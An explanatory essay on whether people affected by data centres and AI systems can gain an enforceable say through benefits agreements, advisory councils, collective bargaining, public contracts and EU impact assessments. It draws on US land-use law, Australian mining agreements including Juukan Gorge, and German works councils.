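# Can Affected Communities Hold Enforceable Say over AI Deployments through Benefits Agreements?

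## What benefits agreements and advisory councils are, and how to tell whether they bind

A benefits agreement is a contract in which a company makes promises to the people its project affects, usually in return for their supporting the project or at least not opposing it. Community groups in American cities have used these contracts since the early 2000s to win jobs, housing and parks from the builders of stadiums, shopping districts and airports. More recently, local governments have begun to sign them with developers of data centres, which house the servers that train and run AI models. Advisory councils, an older device, let residents or experts give their views but leave the decision to someone else. The question is whether either can give communities an enforceable say over AI. A say is enforceable if affected people can compel the deployer to respect their influence over a decision.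 The deployer is the company or public agency that puts a data centre or an AI system into operation. Affected people are those who bear the effects of the data centre or system, whether or not they use it or chose it.

Nearly all the experience with benefits agreements comes from projects at a fixed physical site, and it is uncertain how far that experience applies to software. People who live near a data centre hear its cooling fans, share its water supply and electricity grid, and often vote for the council that must rezone the land. But software that ranks job applicants, flags benefit claims as suspicious, matches faces on police cameras or takes over call-centre work affects people who may live hundreds of miles apart and never learn that it handled their case. The software's users, such as employers or police forces, are often not the ones who suffer from its errors.

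### The instruments

The best-documented kind is the community benefits agreement (CBA), a contract for a particular development project. Julian Gross, in *Community Benefits Agreements*, reserves the term for a private deal between a developer and community organisations. The developer commits to specified benefits, such as local hiring or affordable housing. The organisations promise to support the project while officials decide on it, and they generally give up legal claims against it. Either side can enforce the contract, and an organisation that signs and then testifies against the project has broken it.

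A CBA is public when a local government signs it in place of community groups. Unlike residents, the government can withhold a rezoning or a utility connection, so it can offer approval in exchange for benefits. *Powering Progress*, a World Resources Institute guide to such agreements, reports that private CBAs for data centres remain rare while public ones are becoming more common.

That shift has loosened the meaning of the word "community". *Data Centers* (2026), guidance for municipalities from the New Jersey Division of Local Government Services, defines CBAs as contracts between developers and host municipalities, with no community group among the parties. An agreement's title is also a poor guide to what kind of agreement it is. *Before Breaking Ground*, from the Federation of American Scientists, compares ten agreements between local governments and data centre developers, and only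 the one from Lancaster, Pennsylvania, is titled a CBA. Most of the others have titles such as "development agreement" or "memorandum of agreement".

Three other kinds of contract serve related purposes. A good neighbour agreement is between a business and the surrounding community, and covers the effects of the business's operations. The business accepts limits or monitoring, and the neighbours typically refrain from lawsuits or opposition. An impact and benefit agreement is between a company, most often a mining company, and an Indigenous nation whose land or rights its project affects. These agreements are especially common in Canada. The company offers payments, jobs and environmental safeguards, and the nation offers its consent or support. A collective agreement is between an employer and a union. The employer makes commitments on pay and conditions, and the union usually promises not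 to strike while the agreement runs.

*Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) traces participatory design to Scandinavian researchers of the 1970s and 1980s, who helped unions understand new workplace technologies and bargain with employers over their adoption. For AI that replaces or monitors workers, this kind of collective bargaining is a closer precedent than any benefits agreement for a stadium.

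An advisory council is a body of residents, affected people or experts that a deployer or government consults but that does not make the final decision. Its members give their time and knowledge, and their participation often lends the project some legitimacy. In return, they can present their views and sometimes receive information that outsiders lack. A council is not itself a contract, but a contract or a law can create a council and give it powers beyond advice.

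### From Los Angeles to the data centre

Community benefits agreements grew out of zoning. American cities had long asked developers for roads, parks or school sites as a condition of approval, but the Supreme Court required that such demands relate to the harm the project would do and be roughly proportional to it. Private groups appeared to be free of those limits, which was part of the appeal. Vicki Been (2010), in *Community Benefits Agreements*, noted that they could bargain over wages and hiring, which land use boards do not typically address. By the same logic, a private group could bargain over what an AI system does. Been warned, however, that the limits may still apply where officials require the agreement or make it part of their own approval.

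The first major CBA was the L.A. Live agreement of 2001, for the district around the Staples Center in Los Angeles. Groups in other cities quickly copied it, and Been cited a 2006 count of at least 48 projects. Most of these deals depended on the groups' ability to slow or block a land use approval, though a few depended on a public contract or subsidy. In Minneapolis, the company that won the bid to build a citywide wireless network signed a CBA with a coalition of digital inclusion groups, and agreed to pay into a fund for affordable access, cheap hardware and training. This was an early CBA for a technology rather than a single site. The commitment Been describes provided money for access but did not give the coalition a say in how the network ran.

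Developers and communities later used the model for solar farms, wind projects and transmission lines, many of them in rural areas. Lancaster signed its agreement in late 2025, and Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development* identifies it as the first CBA specific to data centres. The Brookings Institution's *Why community benefit agreements are necessary for data centers* (January 2026) urged AI companies and local leaders to make more such agreements. Tech Policy Press's *Community Benefits from a Hyperscale Data Center Are a Mighty Tall Order*, however, reported doubts from the co-publishers of an early CBA manual. The agreements are hard to find because developers and officials often negotiate under non-disclosure agreements. The Federation of American Scientists' *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements* describes searching news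 reports for hints and then filing public records requests for the unpublished contracts.

### What turns a promise into a contract

A company's pledge in a press release to respect its neighbours is usually not legally binding. Under American law, a contract needs parties who intend to be legally bound and agree on the essential terms, according to the New York City Bar Association's *Contract Formation* (2014). It also needs consideration, meaning something given in exchange, and a duty definite enough for a court to recognise a breach.

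Some scholars have doubted whether community groups give anything that counts as consideration. Gross finds this doubt weak, and contract doctrine supports him. The *Restatement of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, treats any act, promise or forbearance as consideration if one side sought it in exchange for its own promise. Courts in most states do not ask whether the exchange was fair. Even signing away a legal claim that the signer thinks worthless can be enough if the other side bargained for the signature. A neighbourhood group that agrees to stay quiet at a hearing in exchange for a promise has therefore given consideration.

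The same doctrine is less favorable to people affected by an AI system. Someone rejected by a hiring model usually has no hearing to stay away from, and may have no claim to give up because they do not know the model exists. A deployer that publishes a promise to treat applicants fairly has made something closer to a gift than a bargain, and courts enforce promises of gifts only in exceptional cases. Before such people can draft terms, they need something the deployer wants from them. Workers with a union have this, but applicants, claimants and passers-by have a much harder time finding it.

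The law, as well as good drafting, requires definite terms. An Indiana appeals court held that a contract must be "reasonably definite in its material terms", in a ruling included in Albert's *National Survey of Elements of Contract Formation*. Gross accordingly does not count as CBAs agreements merely to negotiate later, or commitments so qualified that nobody could enforce them.

The last thing to check is the remedy for a breach. EBSCO's *Contract law* explains that the injured party can ask a court for compensation or for specific performance, an order to do what was promised. Remedies matter unusually much in a CBA because the groups deliver their side before the project wins approval, while the developer delivers over the years that follow. The developer often does so through later owners, tenants and contractors who never met the groups and, as Gross observes, may have little need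 of their support. By then the groups have used up their leverage and can rely only on the text and on whatever a court will do to enforce it. Been surveyed the field in 2010 and found no state or federal decision squarely about enforcing a CBA, and she thought the remedies for breach were unclear.

### Consultation and power

*A Ladder Of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) is the standard reference on the difference between being heard and having power. Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation to Model Cities, a federal programme for poor urban neighbourhoods, and had seen officials call almost anything "participation". She sorted these practices into eight rungs by how much power citizens had over the result. The bottom two, manipulation and therapy, are ways of managing people. She described the next three (informing, consultation and placation) as tokenism.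 Only the top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, give citizens power.

Arnstein's account of the middle rungs fits many advisory councils. Consultation means surveys, meetings and hearings with no assurance that anyone will act on what residents say. In New Haven, officials told some 300 residents that their meeting counted as participation in planning, then called for a show of hands on items such as a health clinic, which hardly anyone would oppose. Under placation, a few residents get seats and can advise as long as they like, but powerholders keep the right to judge whether the advice is legitimate or feasible. An advisory council with no further powers cannot rise above placation, even if the people who convene it are sincere.

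Consultation can still change a decision. In Arnstein's example from Denver, planners proposed consumer education for residents because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents explained that those shops also gave credit and cashed cheques, and the planners agreed to set up credit institutions instead, which was a better plan. But the residents could have done nothing if the planners had ignored them. Birhane and colleagues apply the argument to AI and report the worry about "participation-washing", in which projects use participants' voices to serve aims already settled.

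Arnstein admitted that the ladder is crude, since neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc and there might be 150 rungs in real life. The ladder also doesn't measure whether a community can enforce a benefits agreement. A coalition that negotiates a private CBA is on the partnership rung the day it signs, because it is bargaining with the developer as a party in its own right. Whether it has any power five years later depends on what it can do about a breach.

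### Five tests of an enforceable say

Five questions fill the gap.

1. Standing: can affected people, or a body answerable to them, invoke the right?
2. Definiteness: is the duty definite enough to be broken?
3. Detection: can they find out that the deployer broke it?
4. Remedy: does a remedy follow without the goodwill of the deployer or an official?
5. Reach: does the duty extend to system behaviour or rollout, or only to money and the site?

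The groups that sign a private CBA have standing to enforce it, but as Been pointed out, the community has usually neither elected nor appointed the people who negotiate it and has no way to hold them to account. A public CBA is enforced by the city, which answers to all its voters, and the people who live closest to the project may be a small minority of them. This problem is worse for an AI system, because many of the people it affects may not vote in the city at all.

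The World Resources Institute's *Community Benefits Frameworks* draws on its database of 72 American agreements and plans signed between 2000 and 2023 to contrast definite promises with indefinite ones. If a developer promises that it "will hire" half its new workers locally, anyone can check by counting them. If it promises only to "endeavor to hire" half locally, showing a breach requires proof that it did not try. A promise to "monitor for bias" in an AI system is similarly indefinite.

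Whether a community can detect a breach depends on who holds the records. In the institute's database, 79% of the agreements and plans have some text on monitoring or reporting, but the duty often falls on the developer and in most cases consists of an annual progress report. Neighbours can hear when a data centre is too loud, but they cannot check its water use themselves. People scored by an algorithm may not even know that they were scored.

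Only 48% of the same documents have any text on enforcement, although about nine in ten are legally binding agreements. Leaving out enforcement terms does not void a contract, and the ordinary remedies remain, but a community group then has to pay for a lawsuit against a much richer opponent. The words "without the goodwill of an official" also exclude agreements that residents can monitor but cannot enforce themselves. Under two New Jersey tax credit programmes, for example, a CBA must set up a committee of residents and community groups that oversees the agreement and reports on it every year. This gives residents a sound way to detect a breach but no remedy of their own. If the committee reports a breach, the state's economic development authority "may" cancel or recapture the credits, but it does not have to.

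An agreement that fails on definiteness or remedy gives nobody an enforceable say, while reach concerns what that say covers. System behaviour covers what an AI system does in use: its outputs, its error rates, the uses its deployer permits and the human review around it. Rollout covers when, where and on whom a deployer introduces, extends or withdraws it. Of the ten data centre agreements that the Federation of American Scientists compared, nine deal with taxes, eight with payments to the community, six with water and five with noise. These terms are about money and the site. They may be the right terms for someone who lives beside the cooling fans, and a noise limit that a resident could enforce would be worth more to them than a seat on an ethics board. But a town could win all of these terms and still have no influence over which people the models in the building are used to judge, watch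 or replace.

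## Finding a decision the deployer cannot take alone

A deployer negotiates when it would lose something by going ahead without a deal, and that possible loss gives the other side leverage. The most dependable source of leverage is a required approval, meaning a consent, vote, permit or bargaining step that the deployer needs from someone else before it can proceed. A data centre usually needs several such approvals from local governments, but an AI system that judges, watches or replaces people often needs no one's approval.

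### What a deal is worth to the deployer

In a hypothetical case, a developer expects to gain $100 million from a data centre in one town and $60 million from the same data centre at its next-best site. If the town can refuse permission, a refusal would cost the developer $40 million. The developer will therefore accept terms that cost it up to $40 million, whether in cash, quieter cooling equipment or a smaller building, and will move if they cost more.

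Suppose instead that the residents cannot refuse the project but can sue. The suit has an even chance of delaying construction for 12 months, and each month of delay costs the developer $2 million. The expected cost of the delay is therefore $12 million, which is the most the developer should pay to settle, leaving aside its legal fees. Residents who can neither refuse nor delay the project can gain nothing by bargaining, though the developer may still choose to give them a playground.

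The ceiling depends on the developer's alternatives, not on how much harm the project does. If the next-best site were worth $95 million, the right of refusal would be worth only $5 million, even if the data centre drained the town's wells. The developer's alternatives also limit the value of delay. At $5 million a month, a 12-month hold-up would cost $60 million, but the developer would rather move and lose $40 million. At even odds, settling the lawsuit would then be worth at most $20 million to the developer.

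These are upper limits, and a community may get much less. A town that badly needs the tax revenue cannot credibly threaten to refuse. The leverage also belongs to whoever can approve the project, so if a council majority wants it, the neighbours can claim any of that $40 million only by putting the councillors' seats at risk. With software, even a firm refusal may give a community little leverage, because a vendor that sells the same model to hundreds of cities loses little when one refuses.

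### What separated strong mining agreements from weak ones

The best comparative evidence on leverage comes from Australian mining. Ciaran O'Faircheallaigh, a political scientist at Griffith University, has compared dozens of agreements between Aboriginal groups and mining companies, many of them made under the Native Title Act 1993. The Act requires a company that wants to mine land where Indigenous people hold traditional rights to negotiate with these traditional owners for at least six months, but it does not let them refuse the mine.

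If the talks fail, either side can ask the National Native Title Tribunal to decide. *Native Title and Mining Negotiations* (O'Faircheallaigh, 2007) reported that the tribunal ruled on 17 mining leases between 1996 and 2006 and allowed all of them, with conditions in only seven cases. By August 2018, the tribunal had allowed developments 111 times and refused them three times, according to *Ensuring Indigenous benefit from large-scale renewable energy projects* (O'Neill, Thorburn and Hunt, 2019). The tribunal also cannot award payments linked to profits or to the value of the minerals, which traditional owners can get only by agreement. A company that walks away therefore loses some time and then almost certainly gets its lease, while the traditional owners may lose everything that was on offer.

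To compare the resulting contracts, O'Faircheallaigh (2004), in *Native Title and Agreement Making in the Mining Industry*, proposed scales for their main components. The scale for environmental management runs as follows:

| Score | What the agreement provides |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Limits on rights the group already has |
| 0 | No relevant terms |
| 1 | The company promises the group that it will obey environmental law |
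| 2 | The company promises to consult affected Indigenous people |
| 3 | The group has a right to information and independent expert advice |
| 4 | The group can propose improvements, and the operator must address them |
| 5 | The two sides decide some or all issues jointly |
| 6 | The group can act alone within set limits |

The scale resembles Arnstein's ladder, with consultation low down and shared decisions near the top. Its important addition is a negative score for a group that gives up its rights under environmental law and gets no other influence in return, which leaves it worse off than if it had signed nothing. O'Faircheallaigh used a single measure for money, the total payments expected over a project's life as a share of the expected value of its output.

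O'Faircheallaigh had information on 73 mining and pipeline projects from 1978 to 2003, including the full text of 46 agreements. Payments ranged from nothing to more than 3% of the value of production. For a mine producing $600 million a year, 3% would be $18 million annually. Project size did not explain the gap, since some small mines paid among the highest shares and had some of the strongest environmental terms. O'Faircheallaigh and Corbett (2005), in *Indigenous Participation in Environmental Management of Mining Projects*, found that most agreements did not increase Aboriginal participation in environmental management, which they attributed to weak bargaining positions. O'Faircheallaigh went on to score the cultural heritage terms of 41 agreements, and his later book covers 45 negotiations across Australia's main mining regions.

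Most of these groups faced the same unhelpful tribunal, but some did much better than others. O'Faircheallaigh attributes the difference to political organisation. The successful groups looked for leverage outside native title law. They intervened in environmental assessments, where they could speed up or slow down a project. They formed alliances with unions and environmentalists, built relationships with officials and journalists over years, and sent senior leaders to deal directly with company executives. They also kept their internal disagreements away from the negotiating table and tried to find funding from other sources, because the company could threaten to stop paying for their negotiators.

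O'Neill and colleagues summarise a comparison of two gas projects with very different results. Traditional owners in the Kimberley region of Western Australia negotiated benefits of $1.5 billion for the Browse project, on land that the government had valued at $30 million for compulsory purchase. Traditional owners at Curtis Island in Queensland got $10 million. The Kimberley groups had stronger organisations, and a less destructive colonial history had left them with stronger native title. Their state government also insisted on substantial benefits, whereas Queensland's let the companies do the legal minimum.

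O'Faircheallaigh (2021), in *Explaining outcomes from negotiated agreements in Australia and Canada*, goes further and argues that political mobilisation, rather than differences in legal regimes, is vital to explaining the results. This challenges the idea that a community should begin by looking for a veto, but the political and legal explanations overlap more than they conflict. Much of the organised groups' work was finding a different approval, such as an environmental permit, and gaining influence over it. Legal rights also helped. The Mirarr people stopped a uranium mine at Jabiluka, in the Northern Territory, through an international campaign, but they also held title under a land rights law stronger than the Native Title Act. They had failed to stop the earlier Ranger mine nearby, when the law did not yet recognise their ownership.

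The Northern Territory's land rights law gave traditional owners a veto over exploration and mining in 1976, subject to a national interest override. Since 1987 the veto has covered only exploration. Companies often object that a consent right would block everything, but a 1997 article published by Cultural Survival, an Indigenous rights organisation, cited the territory's experience as evidence against this. That fits the invented example, in which a town that can refuse does best by accepting a good offer.

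The scores measure what a contract provides, and O'Faircheallaigh himself warned that companies do not always carry out even binding terms. A low score on one subject may mean the group accepted weaker terms there in exchange for stronger ones on a subject that mattered more to it. Confidentiality also makes it impossible to know how representative the collection is. There are few detailed case studies from which to infer causes, and in the gas comparison, organisation, legal rights and government support all varied together, so it is hard to say which of them produced the extra money.

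### What the traditional owners of Juukan Gorge had signed away

A community can lose its leverage through an agreement as well as use it. On 24 May 2020, the mining company Rio Tinto set off a blast to extend an iron ore mine in Western Australia and devastated two rock shelters at Juukan Gorge. One held evidence of some 46,000 years of human occupation. The gorge was sacred to the Puutu Kunti Kurrama and Pinikura people (PKKP), who had signed agreements with the company years before.

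The Parliament of Australia's *Never Again* (2020), the interim report of the inquiry that followed, found that Rio Tinto had four options for expanding the mine. The company chose the only one that required destroying the shelters, because that option gave it the most ore. The inquiry found no evidence that the company presented the four options to the PKKP. The state minister had approved the destruction in 2013, under a 1972 heritage law that gave traditional owners no right of appeal, and the approval stood even after excavations in 2014 showed how exceptional the site was.

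By then the PKKP had contracted away most of their other ways to object. The inquiry's final report (Parliament of Australia, 2021) describes clauses that stopped them from voicing opposition to Rio Tinto's projects, and others that stopped them from seeking state or federal heritage protection without the company's consent. They also had to give 30 business days' notice before applying for federal protection. They learned on 15 May that the blast was days away. On 19 May their corporation told its lawyers to seek an emergency federal declaration, and Rio Tinto's counsel responded that the agreement ruled this out. The explosives the company had already loaded into the rock could not safely stay there for 30 business days.

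The clauses had also kept people quiet much earlier. Donna Meyer, a PKKP director, told the inquiry that the group had wanted to talk to Rio Tinto about its application to destroy the site, but the organisation then representing them advised that the agreement did not allow this. The agreement was 740 pages long, with a separate regional deed of 330 pages, and Meyer said many members would not have read it.

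The regional deed required Rio Tinto to take all practicable measures to avoid sites of special significance, but the company, "acting reasonably", had the final decision on what was practicable. The PKKP had made much more definite promises in return, and terms like theirs would score below zero on O'Faircheallaigh's scale.

The shelters might not have survived even without these clauses. The inquiry described the federal heritage law as "virtually moribund", and the PKKP's lawyer had trouble finding out which minister was responsible for it. But the clauses removed whatever chance there was. The interim report found that most agreements of this kind had contained gag clauses, and it urged companies to remove them. The final report went further and called for traditional owners to have a right to withhold consent, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Juukan Gorge inquiry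 calls for overhaul* (2021). An American coalition that promises not to oppose a data centre runs a similar risk if its promise has no exception for facts that come out later.

### Who could stop a data centre in 2026

Local power over data centres has grown quickly. A non-exhaustive list from the Federation of American Scientists includes 42 local ordinances, ballot measures and similar actions across 24 states. Of these, 33 date from 2026, six from 2025 and two from 2024. Fourteen of the 42 were moratoria, which temporarily ban new projects while officials write permanent rules, and 23 were zoning ordinances.

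The most useful of these changes for bargaining may be the move from automatic approval to special permits. In many places a developer could build a data centre "by right", meaning that staff had to approve any plans that met the zoning code and nobody could withhold approval to negotiate terms. Fairfax and Loudoun counties in Virginia, Atlanta and others now require a special permit, and a planning commission or council must hold a public hearing and can refuse it. A local government can therefore ask for terms before it approves each project, without banning data centres.

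A moratorium creates delay instead. In the invented example, a 12-month pause that was certain to happen would cost the developer $24 million, twice the value of the lawsuit. But a moratorium usually applies to every developer, so officials cannot easily let one out early in exchange for concessions. It is mainly useful for giving a local government time to decide what it wants. Officials the federation interviewed advised others to decide whether, where and on what conditions they would accept data centres before negotiating with a developer.

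New York has tried this on a larger scale. In July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order imposing the country's first statewide moratorium, although the legislature had already passed a one-year pause of its own (Hughes, 2026, *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*). The governor's announcement, carried in WebWire's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, describes a pause of up to one year in state environmental permits for new hyperscale data centres, the very large facilities that cloud and AI companies use. During the pause the state is to write new rules and a "community investment framework" to help localities get money from developers. Bisnow, which covers the property industry, put the halted development at $10 billion in its headline, *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development*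 (2026). The environmental law group Earthjustice (2026) welcomed the order but called it "just a start", and pressed the governor to sign a separate bill on data centre development. The affected towns do not control the pause. The governor can presumably lift it, and it will end by July 2027 unless it is extended.

Voters have taken some decisions for themselves. In June 2026, 86% of voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban on data centres, which the federation identifies as the first enacted by voters anywhere in the country. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, 66% voted to require voter approval before the city offers a data centre developer any tax incentive. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counted 41 local measures in the November elections, and voters went against data centres in all but one. Ohio had 21, including outright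 bans in Granville, Piqua and three other places, and bans on data centres using more than 25 megawatts in four others. Some measures elsewhere were only advisory.

Monterey Park's ban gives residents the strongest possible protection from the site's effects, but it leaves them with nothing to negotiate, since no official can trade it away for a better project. Port Washington's rule gives voters a part in the negotiation, but their leverage can be no greater than the value of the incentive. A developer will not accept terms costing $20 million to get a tax break worth $15 million, and one that can do without the tax break does not need the voters' approval.

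After the council of Frederick County, Maryland, approved a 2,614-acre zone for data centres, residents who opposed it sought a referendum in November 2026 to cancel it. The Maryland Supreme Court blocked the vote, holding that zoning ordinances are not subject to referendum and that the question was unclear in any case. The county has since concluded a benefits agreement with the developer, which it opened to public comment. The county thus had a say in the project, but those residents lost the one route that would have let them overrule the county.

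States can also narrow what local governments may ask for. Texas counties have no general zoning power, so a developer who builds outside city limits may need no land use approval from any local body. The Texas Regulatory Consistency Act of 2023 prevents cities and counties from regulating in several fields that state law covers, including labour and property. In 2025 an appeals court overturned a ruling that declared the act unconstitutional. Texas governments can still bargain over incentives, as in the El Paso contract in the federation's collection, which is an "economic development program agreement". In 2016, after Nashville voters approved a local hiring rule for public construction projects, Tennessee stopped cities from imposing such rules. It also bars cities from making their contractors pay higher wages than the law requires.

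These limits apply to governments, so private groups have more freedom. In 2018 the coalition Stand Up Nashville got wage terms in a private CBA with the owners of a new soccer team, when the owners needed the city council's vote for their stadium. The state had restricted what the council could demand, but the council's vote still gave the coalition leverage. A state can also remove the local approval itself, which leaves a private group with much less leverage.

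### Bargaining and co-determination at work

Employees with a union or a works council have the clearest legal route to a say over an AI system. In the United States, the National Labor Relations Act requires a private employer to bargain with a union that represents its workers over wages, hours and other conditions of employment. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the law, held in the 1997 *Colgate-Palmolive* case that this duty covers hidden workplace cameras. Software that tracks keystrokes or scores calls is similar, so a union has a good argument that an employer cannot introduce it without bargaining.

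The law is less settled for AI that replaces workers. In *Fibreboard* (1964) the Supreme Court required an employer to bargain before replacing its maintenance staff with a contractor's workers doing the same jobs. In *First National Maintenance* (1981) it held that an employer could shut part of its business without bargaining over the decision, but had to bargain over the effects, such as severance pay. Replacing call-centre workers with a model might resemble either case. If *First National Maintenance* applies, the union can negotiate what the dismissed workers get, but not whether they are replaced.

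Even where the duty to bargain is clear, it does not give the union a right to refuse the change. The law does not require either side to agree or make a concession. An employer must hold off on the change while bargaining continues, but once talks reach a genuine impasse, it can generally impose its last offer. The union can therefore delay the change, and it can also threaten to strike. It may already have given up some of its power to delay, because many union contracts reserve decisions about technology to management. Other contracts limit management's control over technology, and journalists at Politico have used their contract's AI terms against their employer. Only about 6% of private sector employees in the United States belong to a union, and the duty does not cover independent contractors, such as most gig drivers.

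German law gives workers more say. Employees in all but the smallest workplaces can elect a works council, a body that represents them to management and is legally separate from the union. Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act gives the council a right of co-determination over technical devices designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court has long read "designed to" as covering any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. The right therefore extends to much ordinary office software and nearly any AI system that logs what identifiable employees do.

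Co-determination means that the employer cannot introduce the system until the council agrees. If they cannot agree, a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair who breaks ties makes a decision that binds both. The committee can therefore approve a system over the council's objection if it finds the terms fair, but the employer cannot go ahead before the committee decides. If it tries, the council can ask a court to stop it. Of all the approvals considered here, this comes closest to an enforceable say over system behaviour, because the council can hold out for limits on what data the system collects, who sees the results and whether managers may use them in discipline.

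The works council's power still has gaps. In 2024 the Hamburg labour court declined to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts, because the employer could not see the data and so could not use it to monitor anyone. When a company automates jobs away on a large scale, the council can usually force it to compensate the workers under a "social plan", but cannot veto the cuts. Fewer than half of German private sector employees have a works council. A council also represents only the workforce, so a customer turned down by an AI system, or a member of the public monitored by one, has no place in the procedure.

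### Public contracts and the EU's impact assessments

Public agencies usually have to buy their AI systems, and the purchase may need someone else's approval. Many city councils vote on contracts above a certain value, so residents know when the decision will be made, have a document to examine, and can press elected officials. Minneapolis's wireless network showed that a bidder for a public contract may sign a CBA to win support. An agency can also write conditions on testing, error rates or human review into the contract, and can do so again at each renewal.

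However, the vendor needs approval from the agency, not from the people the system will assess. A welfare claimant has no vote on the contract for fraud detection software, and procurement law generally lets losing bidders, rather than affected people, challenge an award. The approval is also fairly easy to avoid. An agency can take a free trial, keep the price under the threshold for a vote or join a contract that another government has negotiated. Sometimes the vendor adds an AI feature to software the agency already uses, without any action by the agency. Some American cities have closed part of this gap with ordinances that require a council vote on surveillance technology.

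The European Union's AI Act may look as if it creates an approval of a more general kind. Article 27 requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk AI system. The assessment must describe:

- how, for how long and how often the deployer will use the system
- which groups of people it is likely to affect, and what specific harms it might do them
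- what human oversight there will be
- what the deployer will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain

The deployer then sends the results to the national authority that supervises the market.

None of this gives affected people a right of consent. The deployer writes the assessment itself and notifies the authority, but does not need to wait for permission. A recital explaining the Act's purpose suggests that deployers could involve representatives of affected groups where appropriate, but it creates no duty. The process therefore need not reach even the level of consultation on Arnstein's ladder. A deployer that finds a serious risk to claimants, describes the measures it will take and files the form has done what Article 27 requires, even if every claimant objects.

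The duty is also narrower than its name implies. It covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A private firm that uses a model to choose among job applicants generally falls outside it, although the Act counts hiring systems as high-risk. Such a firm must tell workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace, and tell applicants that it is using one on them, but the Act requires nothing more on this point. None of these duties applies yet. Deployers were to begin the assessments in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect that July, postponed the rules for these systems to 2 December 2027.

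The assessments could still help people who have leverage from another source. A works council or city council could demand to see the assessment before it votes on a system, and a deployer that has put a risk in writing will find it hard to claim later that nobody foresaw it.

### Rollouts that need nobody's approval

In most of the United States, a private company whose workers have no union needs no one's permission to introduce software that screens job applicants, ranks prospective tenants, scans shoppers' faces or takes over call-centre work. It must obey anti-discrimination and other laws, and some places add further duties. New York City, for example, requires employers to commission a bias audit of automated hiring tools and to notify candidates. An employer that has done both can use the tool even if every candidate objects.

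Illinois comes nearest to an exception. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a private company to get a person's written consent before it collects a face scan or fingerprint, and lets people sue if it does not. This form of approval is unusually direct because the affected people give it themselves, but each person decides alone. A job applicant who refuses a face scan may lose the chance of the job, and the employer can turn to the next applicant. Only a large number of people refusing together would put pressure on the employer, and applicants for the same job have little reason to trust one another and usually no way to meet.

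People with no approval decision to use as leverage can still try what Aboriginal groups did when the tribunal offered them nothing. Research by Katherine Trebeck, which O'Neill and colleagues describe, found that relatively powerless groups could influence mining companies by threatening their reputation and, through it, their profits. This works best against a well-known company with a visible site, and less well against a firm that sells screening software to employers and that job applicants have never heard of.

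Lawsuits may offer more leverage. Derek Mobley alleges that screening tools from the software company Workday discriminated against him, and in 2025 a federal judge in California allowed him to pursue an age discrimination claim on behalf of other applicants over 40. A suit of that size gives a company a reason to settle, and a settlement can include terms on how the software works. But this leverage depends on a plausible claim that the company broke the law, so people whom a system lawfully ranks last or replaces don't have it.

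## Settling who bargains and who signs

Normally only the parties to a contract can enforce it, so who signs a benefits agreement largely determines who can enforce it later. In the United States, the signatory is usually a coalition of community groups or a local government.

| | A coalition signs | A local government signs |
|---|---|---|
| Who may sue | The groups that signed, plus anyone to whom the contract gives rights | The government; residents rarely can unless the contract says so |
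| Who is accountable | Leaders answer to their own members, if they have any | Officials answer to all voters |
| Money and expertise | Often volunteers and donated legal help | Paid staff and lawyers, though small towns have few |
| Publicity rules | Usually none | Open-meeting and public records laws, with exceptions |

According to *Model CBAs and Community Benefits Ordinances* (2019), coalitions typically form around one project and negotiate from scratch. They have a lot to learn quickly, and their agreements vary widely in scope, oversight and enforceability. Negotiating over a data centre is harder still, because judging an offer may require a hydrologist and a grid engineer. The World Resources Institute recommends that developers pay into a municipal fund that both local officials and community groups could use to hire independent experts.

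A community can have more than one kind of signatory. Los Angeles wrote the terms of the L.A. Live agreement into its own contract with the developer, so both the city and the groups could enforce them. Vicki Been recommended this for any city that takes private agreements into account. The groups can still sue if officials lose interest, and the city can sue if the groups fold.

Elected officials' signatures do not guarantee that a community is represented. In 2006 the Bronx borough president and the borough's city council delegation signed a CBA with the New York Yankees, weeks before the city approved a new stadium that would pave over parkland. No community group signed or took part in the talks. According to the Partnership for Working Families' *Common Challenges in Negotiating Community Benefits Agreements* (2016), the team promised Bronx non-profits $800,000 a year for 40 years, and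 the officials who signed would also appoint the person in charge of distributing it. The money was years late, and critics accused the fund of supporting groups with little local credibility. Because only the team made commitments, it is unclear whether the document is a valid contract.

### What the Constitution lets a government demand

The main legal argument for private agreements is that the Constitution limits what governments can demand from developers. In *Nollan* (1987), a California agency would let a couple build a larger beach house only if they let the public walk along their beachfront. The agency was concerned that the house would block the view of the sea from the road. The Supreme Court held that the demand lacked the necessary connection to this harm, because a path along the sand would not restore the view. In *Dolan* (1994), an Oregon city would let a shop owner build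 a bigger store only if she gave up land for a floodplain and a cycle path. The demand was related to flooding and traffic, but the Court held that the city had not shown it was roughly proportional to the store's likely effect on either.

Two later rulings made these tests harder to avoid. *Koontz* (2013) applied them to demands for money, and to cases where the government refuses a permit because the applicant rejected its demand. *Sheetz* (2024) held that a condition is not exempt from scrutiny just because a legislature imposed it on everyone.

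Suppose a data centre would need a new $4 million water main, and the town will approve the project only if the developer pays for it. That demand should pass both tests. A demand for $20 million towards the same main would fail on proportionality, and a demand for a $4 million theatre would fail on connection. A demand that the companies renting the servers test their hiring models for bias would probably fail on connection too, because the rejection of a job applicant in another state is not an effect of the building on the town.

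Private groups can ask for any of these things, but Been warned that a coalition may lose this freedom if officials insist on a deal with it. New York officials had sometimes suggested agreements or joined the talks, and the parties often announced deals just before a crucial vote. A court might also object that officials had handed their power to the neighbours. In 1928 the Supreme Court struck down a Seattle rule that let nearby owners block a home for the elderly poor for any reason. The World Resources Institute's proposal to make a CBA a condition of approval for large projects could face both challenges.

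A developer happy with its deal has little reason to sue. The tests also apply differently to subsidies. As Been explained, a government that offers a developer money can attach conditions, and a developer that dislikes them can decline. Terms on wages, or on what the servers may run, are therefore less open to legal challenge if a town attaches them to a tax abatement instead of a rezoning.

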